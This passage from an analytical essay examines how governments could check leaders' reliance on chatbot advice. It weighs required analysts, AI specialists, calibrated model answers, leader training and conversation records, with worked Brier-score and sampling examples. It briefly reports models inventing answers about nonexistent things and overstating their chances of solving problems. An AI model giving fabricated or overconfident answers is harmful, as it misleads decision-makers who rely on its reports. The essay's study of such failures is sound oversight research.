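*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. But the civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm had led to discrimination in childcare benefits, so they may have been unusually wary. The algorithm also gave only a prediction, without the fluent explanation a chatbot would add.

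Civil servants who handle cases still differ considerably from a head of government. Horowitz and Kahn note that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior military staff, not for "elites working in the White House". They argue that elites often think much as the public does, which may be true of identifying aircraft. But cadets aged about 22 differed from other people their age on the same task, so it would be risky to assume that a 70-year-old president would behave like either group.

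Another difference is that everyone in the aircraft experiment gave an answer before seeing the advice, and most people then kept it. A leader often asks a chatbot because they have no answer yet, and then has nothing to compare the reply with. Such a leader would probably accept wrong answers far more often than 18% of the time. But a president has days to think about sanctions and could ask other people, while the participants had seconds to identify an aircraft.

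None of these experiments compared leaders who received the same AI advice with and without an analyst. A trial could do this by asking each leader a series of policy questions whose answers the researchers knew but the leader did not. All the leaders would read the same replies from a language model, some of them wrong, and a randomly selected group would also hear from an analyst familiar with the model. Each leader would then make a choice and say how confident they were.

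The trial would also need a group of leaders who heard only a general warning that AI makes mistakes. If their trust fell equally for right and wrong answers, while leaders with an analyst grew more doubtful mainly of the wrong ones, the analyst's knowledge would explain the difference. Researchers could borrow part of the design from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which people saw ChatGPT-5's answers to logic problems either alone or with a language model's explanation, an expert's explanation, or probabilities. The expert explained the problem, but an analyst would also need to explain where the model tends to fail.

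Finding enough leaders would be difficult. Suppose an analyst reduced the chance of accepting a wrong answer from 18% to 8%, the difference between the public and the cadets. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, researchers would need about 175 decisions on wrong answers in each group, even if every decision came from a different person. There are too few heads of government for this, and asking each one many questions would only partly help, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Former ministers and senior officials in crisis exercises would be more realistic participants.

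## Ways to put a check back

Governments can decide who should check a language model's answers without waiting for such a trial. They already have rules for checking other kinds of analysis, and the US Army is training officers to specialise in AI. Developers could make the models better at indicating uncertainty, leaders could learn to question the models, and staff could save the conversations for others to review. Each remedy would restore some of the analyst's six tasks, such as framing the question and noticing when it falls outside the model's range.

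### A required human analyst

The simplest rule would bar a leader from acting on a language model's answer until an analyst has checked it. A good analyst could then do all six tasks. One British and two American sets of rules come close to this rule.

Britain's rules, set out in the Government Analysis Function's AQuA Book, divide responsibility among a commissioner (here, the minister), an analyst, a separate assurer and an approver. An earlier edition did not include the approver among the main roles. The analyst and the commissioner agree the question in writing before the work starts. The analyst also logs each assumption, how much it matters, who made it and who signed it off. AI and other "black box" models, whose inner workings are hard to see, depend more on subject experts to check the results.

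The AQuA Book defines analysis to include interpreting information for use in decisions, which arguably covers a minister's chatbot query. It states that all analysis "shall" have some independent assurance. A minister who queries a chatbot alone has nobody to provide that assurance, so on a literal reading the query breaks the rules. But the guidance does not mention commissioners of analysis who query a chatbot themselves, and a minister could argue that a quick question is not analysis.

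The Pentagon's rules concern the model more than the people. *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) applies to models that support the Defense Department's decisions. Verification means checking that a model matches its developers' design. Validation means finding out how accurately it represents the real world for a particular use, and accreditation is the official decision that it is acceptable for that use. So a simulation accredited for comparing two tank guns would need a new accreditation before anyone used it to predict the length of a war.

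This is a good way to catch out-of-range questions, because somebody has to define the range in advance. It is hard to apply to a language model, which people use for almost anything. The department could accredit one for summarising reports, but "answering the secretary's questions" is too vague a use to test. The instruction does not mention AI, and it binds only the department's own organisations, so it would not cover a president's query.

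The department may also have less time for such checks than before. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), a commentary in the national security publication War on the Rocks, reports that the department's AI strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing rules unless a statute requires them. The accreditation rules are a departmental instruction, so the board could presumably waive at least some of them.

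The intelligence agencies have rules for how analysts report doubt. Congress required better caveats in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, responded with a directive, ICD 203. The revised version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), defines "very likely" as a probability of 80–95% and "roughly even chance" as 45–55%. Analysts must keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the evidence. For example, they could write, "The ship is very likely carrying weapons parts. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one document." They should also state any assumption the argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

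The directive has not fully standardised how analysts report doubt. It did not define levels of confidence, so analysts and agencies have used the term inconsistently, according to a research note from the National Intelligence University. It also covers only the "analytic products" of intelligence agencies, so it does not apply to a chatbot's reply to a president.

None of these rules clearly covers a leader's own chatbot query. A government could extend them, but the evidence that a required analyst would help is mostly historical. Kent's warnings about Nike-X and the Minuteman warhead show that an analyst can change a leader's mind, but not how often a compulsory check would. Formal checks also miss errors. The AQuA Book describes one in the allocation of English school funding for 2024–25 that the education department's quality assurance missed. A leader can also evade the rule by not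 telling anyone about the query.

### Specialist staff for AI

An analyst who knows about tax or missiles may not know where a language model goes wrong, so a government could give leaders an AI specialist to help choose a model, test it and recognise questions it handles badly.

The US Army created a career field for AI officers, called 49B, on 31 October 2025. Its officers receive graduate-level training and learn to build, deploy and maintain AI systems. Officers could apply to transfer in January and February 2026, and those selected were due to change jobs by 1 October, but it was unclear how many the army wanted, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

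The stated purpose of the Army's new AI officers is to speed up the use of AI, including by helping commanders make faster decisions (U.S. Army, *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers*, 2025). The announcement does not mention checking a model's answers for a commander. An officer whose promotion depends on getting AI into use has a reason to play down its faults, as did the missile officers in MacKenzie's trough. To act as a check, the officer would also need to be rewarded for finding faults.

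Other new posts are explicitly advisory. The army has created a job for robotics technicians, who will advise commanders on how to deploy autonomous systems (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). It also commissions technology executives as part-time advisers to senior leaders, and a second group joined in June 2026 (U.S. Army, *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*). These executives may know a great deal about AI, but those whose companies sell it would have the same conflict of interest that Musk had in the Oval Office.

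There is little evidence yet on whether such staff reduce over-trust. The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did, but their knowledge of AI did not explain the difference. That suggests hiring specialists for their ability to investigate a particular model as well as their general knowledge of AI.

A specialist could test the model on the leader's own past questions. Suppose the test has 50 old questions about whether foreign governments would back down, all with known outcomes that the model could not have seen. If the model gets 20 right, its true accuracy on such questions is probably between about 26% and 54%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that a leader who feels 90% sure of the model's answers is too confident in them. The specialist could repeat the test whenever the model changed.

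This remedy fails if there are too few specialists to do the testing. In May 2026, the Pentagon went from allowing one company's advanced models on its most secret networks to allowing eight companies' models. Kane and Chaudhry complain that it did not expand its evaluation staff to match. A leader can also avoid the specialist by using a chatbot on a personal phone, and the specialist usually has no way to know.

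### Calibrated answers and refusals

A language model that gave accurate probabilities, or declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong, would show leaders how uncertain its answers were and flag some out-of-range questions, as expert intermediaries once did. Leaders would have this check even when using the model alone.

Researchers often score stated probabilities with the Brier score. For each answer, they take the probability the model gave of being right and subtract 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong. They square the result and average it over all the answers:

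Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A score of zero is perfect. A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total before averaging, because (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, while a wrong answer given with the same confidence adds 0.81. A model cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

In the opening example, 70 of the minister's 100 forecasts are right. These include 63 of the 70 forecasts on familiar questions and 7 of the 30 on unfamiliar ones. Each project gains £1 million if its forecast is right and loses £4 million if it is wrong, so the minister should approve only projects with more than an 80% chance of success. The table shows what happens if the minister believes the probabilities.

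| Stated probabilities | Brier score | Result for the minister |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 | 0.25 | Approves all and loses £50 million |
| 70% for all 100 | 0.21 | Approves none and gains nothing |
| 90% for familiar questions, 23% for unfamiliar ones | 0.12 | Approves 70 and gains £35 million |

The forecasts are the same in every row. A model that gave a probability of 70% every time would be well calibrated overall, but it wouldn't help the minister choose between projects. The probabilities in the last row are worth £35 million because they separate the familiar questions from the unfamiliar ones.

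The best models now do fairly well on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* used multiple-choice questions with four options. Lower scores are better, and random guesses at 25% confidence would score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Within each generation, the larger model had the better score. A leader using a small, cheap model might therefore get much worse warnings than one using a large model from the same company.

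These scores reflect more than calibration, because a model that gets more answers right also tends to score better. A good score on short questions also doesn't mean that a model can judge its chances on hard ones. When Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to solve open problems in geometry, its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time or the roughly 0.09 by saying 10%. The model often mistook a plausible outline for something close to a complete proof. A plausible outline of how sanctions might topple a government could mislead it in the same way, and nobody can check that kind of outline with a proof.

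An analyst who has kept a model's past results can correct its estimates. One model solved 3 of the 8 problems it gave itself an 80–89% chance of solving, so a leader could read its "85%" as closer to one in three, though eight problems are too few for a precise correction.

Refusals are harder to interpret. On *ConfidenceBench*, most refusals came on questions about particular words in well-known texts, and most of those were because of copyright rather than doubt. A leader who took them as signs of uncertainty would have misunderstood them. *AbstentionBench* found that many models also fail to refuse when they should. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, another 2025 benchmark, on which advanced models invented answers about things that did not exist up to 94% of the time.

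A stated probability is usually more useful than a refusal, because the right threshold for refusing depends on the stakes. The minister needs 80% for these projects but might accept 55% for a cheap, easily reversed trial, so a developer cannot choose one threshold that suits both. But a leader can ignore a probability as easily as a written caveat, and more easily than an analyst.

### Training leaders

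Training could teach leaders to do some of the analyst's work themselves, especially framing the question and varying the assumptions. A president who learns to ask "What would make this answer wrong?" or to phrase the question the opposite way might discover how much the answer depends on the wording.

General advice to be careful with hard questions would not be enough, because the tasks that are hard for language models differ from those that are hard for people. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, gives an example from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols argues that commanders should judge AI systems by their record on real tasks, much as they judge whether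 a unit is qualified for a mission. His experience comes partly from a hobby project in which AI agents search for cheap computer hardware, where mistakes do far less harm than in a war.

Leaders rarely get the feedback that this kind of learning needs. It may take years to find out whether sanctions worked, and even then nobody knows what would have happened without them. Training can provide quicker feedback by using questions with known answers. According to the Government Analysis Function, Britain's energy department already does something similar when it has staff examine a sabotaged model to learn the department's checking procedures.

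A version for ministers could give them 20 answers from a language model, some with planted mistakes, and ask how sure they were that each was correct. The trainer would then reveal the mistakes and work out each minister's Brier score. The exercise would need plenty of correct answers, or ministers might learn to distrust everything.

Existing training mostly reaches analysts. ICD 203, for example, requires annual training for intelligence analysts but not for the leaders who read their work. The AQuA Book does tell senior leaders to learn to identify uncertainty, and it makes decision-makers responsible for challenging analysts about it. The West Point result is at best indirect evidence that training works, since the academy may select people who are already careful. Training also goes out of date when a new model has different weaknesses, and busy leaders can skip it or forget it under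 pressure.

### Keeping prompts and answers

A record of the leader's exchange with the model lets other people do the analyst's work afterwards. They can see how the leader framed the question, check the facts in the answer and ask again with different assumptions. They can prevent a mistake if they read the record before the leader acts, but after that they can only learn from it.

A reviewer would need a record of the whole conversation, the name and version of the model, any files it searched and, if possible, its standing instructions. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a different answer the next day came from a change in the question's wording, a change in the model or chance. The Department of Defense already requires similar records for its simulations, including the model's version, intended use, known limits and accreditation decision.

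Staff could also use the records to measure how often the answers were wrong, by scoring every factual answer and forecast instead of only a famous one like Grok's about Venezuela.

Reviewers can check a sample of a leader's conversations with the model. Suppose a leader has 500 conversations in a year, and five contain a serious error. If reviewers read a random 10%, they have about a 41% chance of reading at least one of the five (1 − 0.9⁵). If they read every conversation about military action and a sample of the rest, they would probably find more of the errors that matter.

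The evidence for this remedy is a handful of cases, such as a Gemini answer that Lee Jae-myung published and an opponent then tested. The dispute over White House chatbot records shows how weak the duty to keep them can be. Raskin and Garcia asked what systems the White House had for detecting people who broke its rules, FedScoop reports. A leader who wants no record can use a private account or borrow somebody else's phone. Strict rules might encourage this, or discourage leaders from asking basic questions that would be embarrassing if made public. A government could reduce that risk by letting a small, trusted group review the conversations and by delaying publication for years.

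### The remedies compared

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Remedy | Tasks restored | Strength of evidence | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required analyst | All six, if the analyst is good | Moderate: detailed historical cases, but no trial with leaders | Easy if the leader asks in private |
| AI specialists | Choosing the model and spotting out-of-range questions | Weak: the posts are new | Easy, because the leader need not consult them |
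| Calibrated answers and refusals | Reporting doubt and, in part, spotting out-of-range questions | Strong that the best models can do it on short questions, weak for policy | Very easy to ignore, but harder to avoid seeing |
| Training leaders | Framing the question and varying the assumptions | Weak and indirect | Easy to skip or forget |
| Keeping records | Checking inputs and varying assumptions, usually afterwards | Weak: a few cases | Easy with a private device |

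### Ignored warnings, shared errors and lost time

Leaders can ignore all of these remedies, as Blair seems to have ignored the warning that a source was unproven. One reply is that leaders are supposed to decide, and an adviser who could overrule them would be a different and more worrying kind of safeguard. Nichols similarly argues that commanders must take responsibility for the risks of the AI systems they direct. Rules can still make it more awkward to ignore a warning. Under the AQuA Book, a commissioner who does not apply the limits on an analysis should explain why. A written explanation would at least show a successor or an inquiry that the leader had received the warning, though a leader could still refuse to write one.

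Analysts might also use the same language model as the leader and repeat its mistakes. Suppose the model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and an analyst working from other sources would catch 14 of those errors and miss 6. If the analyst instead checks half of the answers by asking the same model and accepting what it says, the analyst misses all 10 errors in that half and 3 in the other half. The leader then receives 13 wrong answers that appear to have been checked independently.

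The AQuA Book's requirement for a separate assurer does not fully solve this, because the analyst and the assurer can consult the same chatbot. A better rule would require the analyst to write down a view before seeing the model's answer, and to check important claims against the original evidence, as the officials who stopped the operation against the Chinese ship did. Asking a different company's model may also help, but models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistakes.

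The objection about time is strongest in war. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Checking each target for ten minutes would take 167 hours of work, which would require seven people on duty throughout the 24 hours. A military headquarters could find seven people, but they would need to know the targets well, and ten minutes may not be enough to discover that a building is now a school.

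The AQuA Book allows staff to skip steps when the need for an answer outweighs the risk of a poor one. If they run out of time for proper checks, they should say so in a statement of the known limits. A leader who dislikes being checked could abuse this exception by calling almost anything urgent. But many decisions described as crises leave more time than a targeting list does. A president considering sanctions can usually wait an hour for a regional specialist to read the answer.

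Staff can also do the slow work of testing a model before a crisis begins. Kane and Chaudhry argue that hurried testing is self-defeating, because people in the field learn to distrust a system whose faults nobody has mapped, and then stop using it. A specialist who had already tested the model on 50 past confrontations, and found that it was bad at predicting whether governments would back down, could give that warning in less than a minute.
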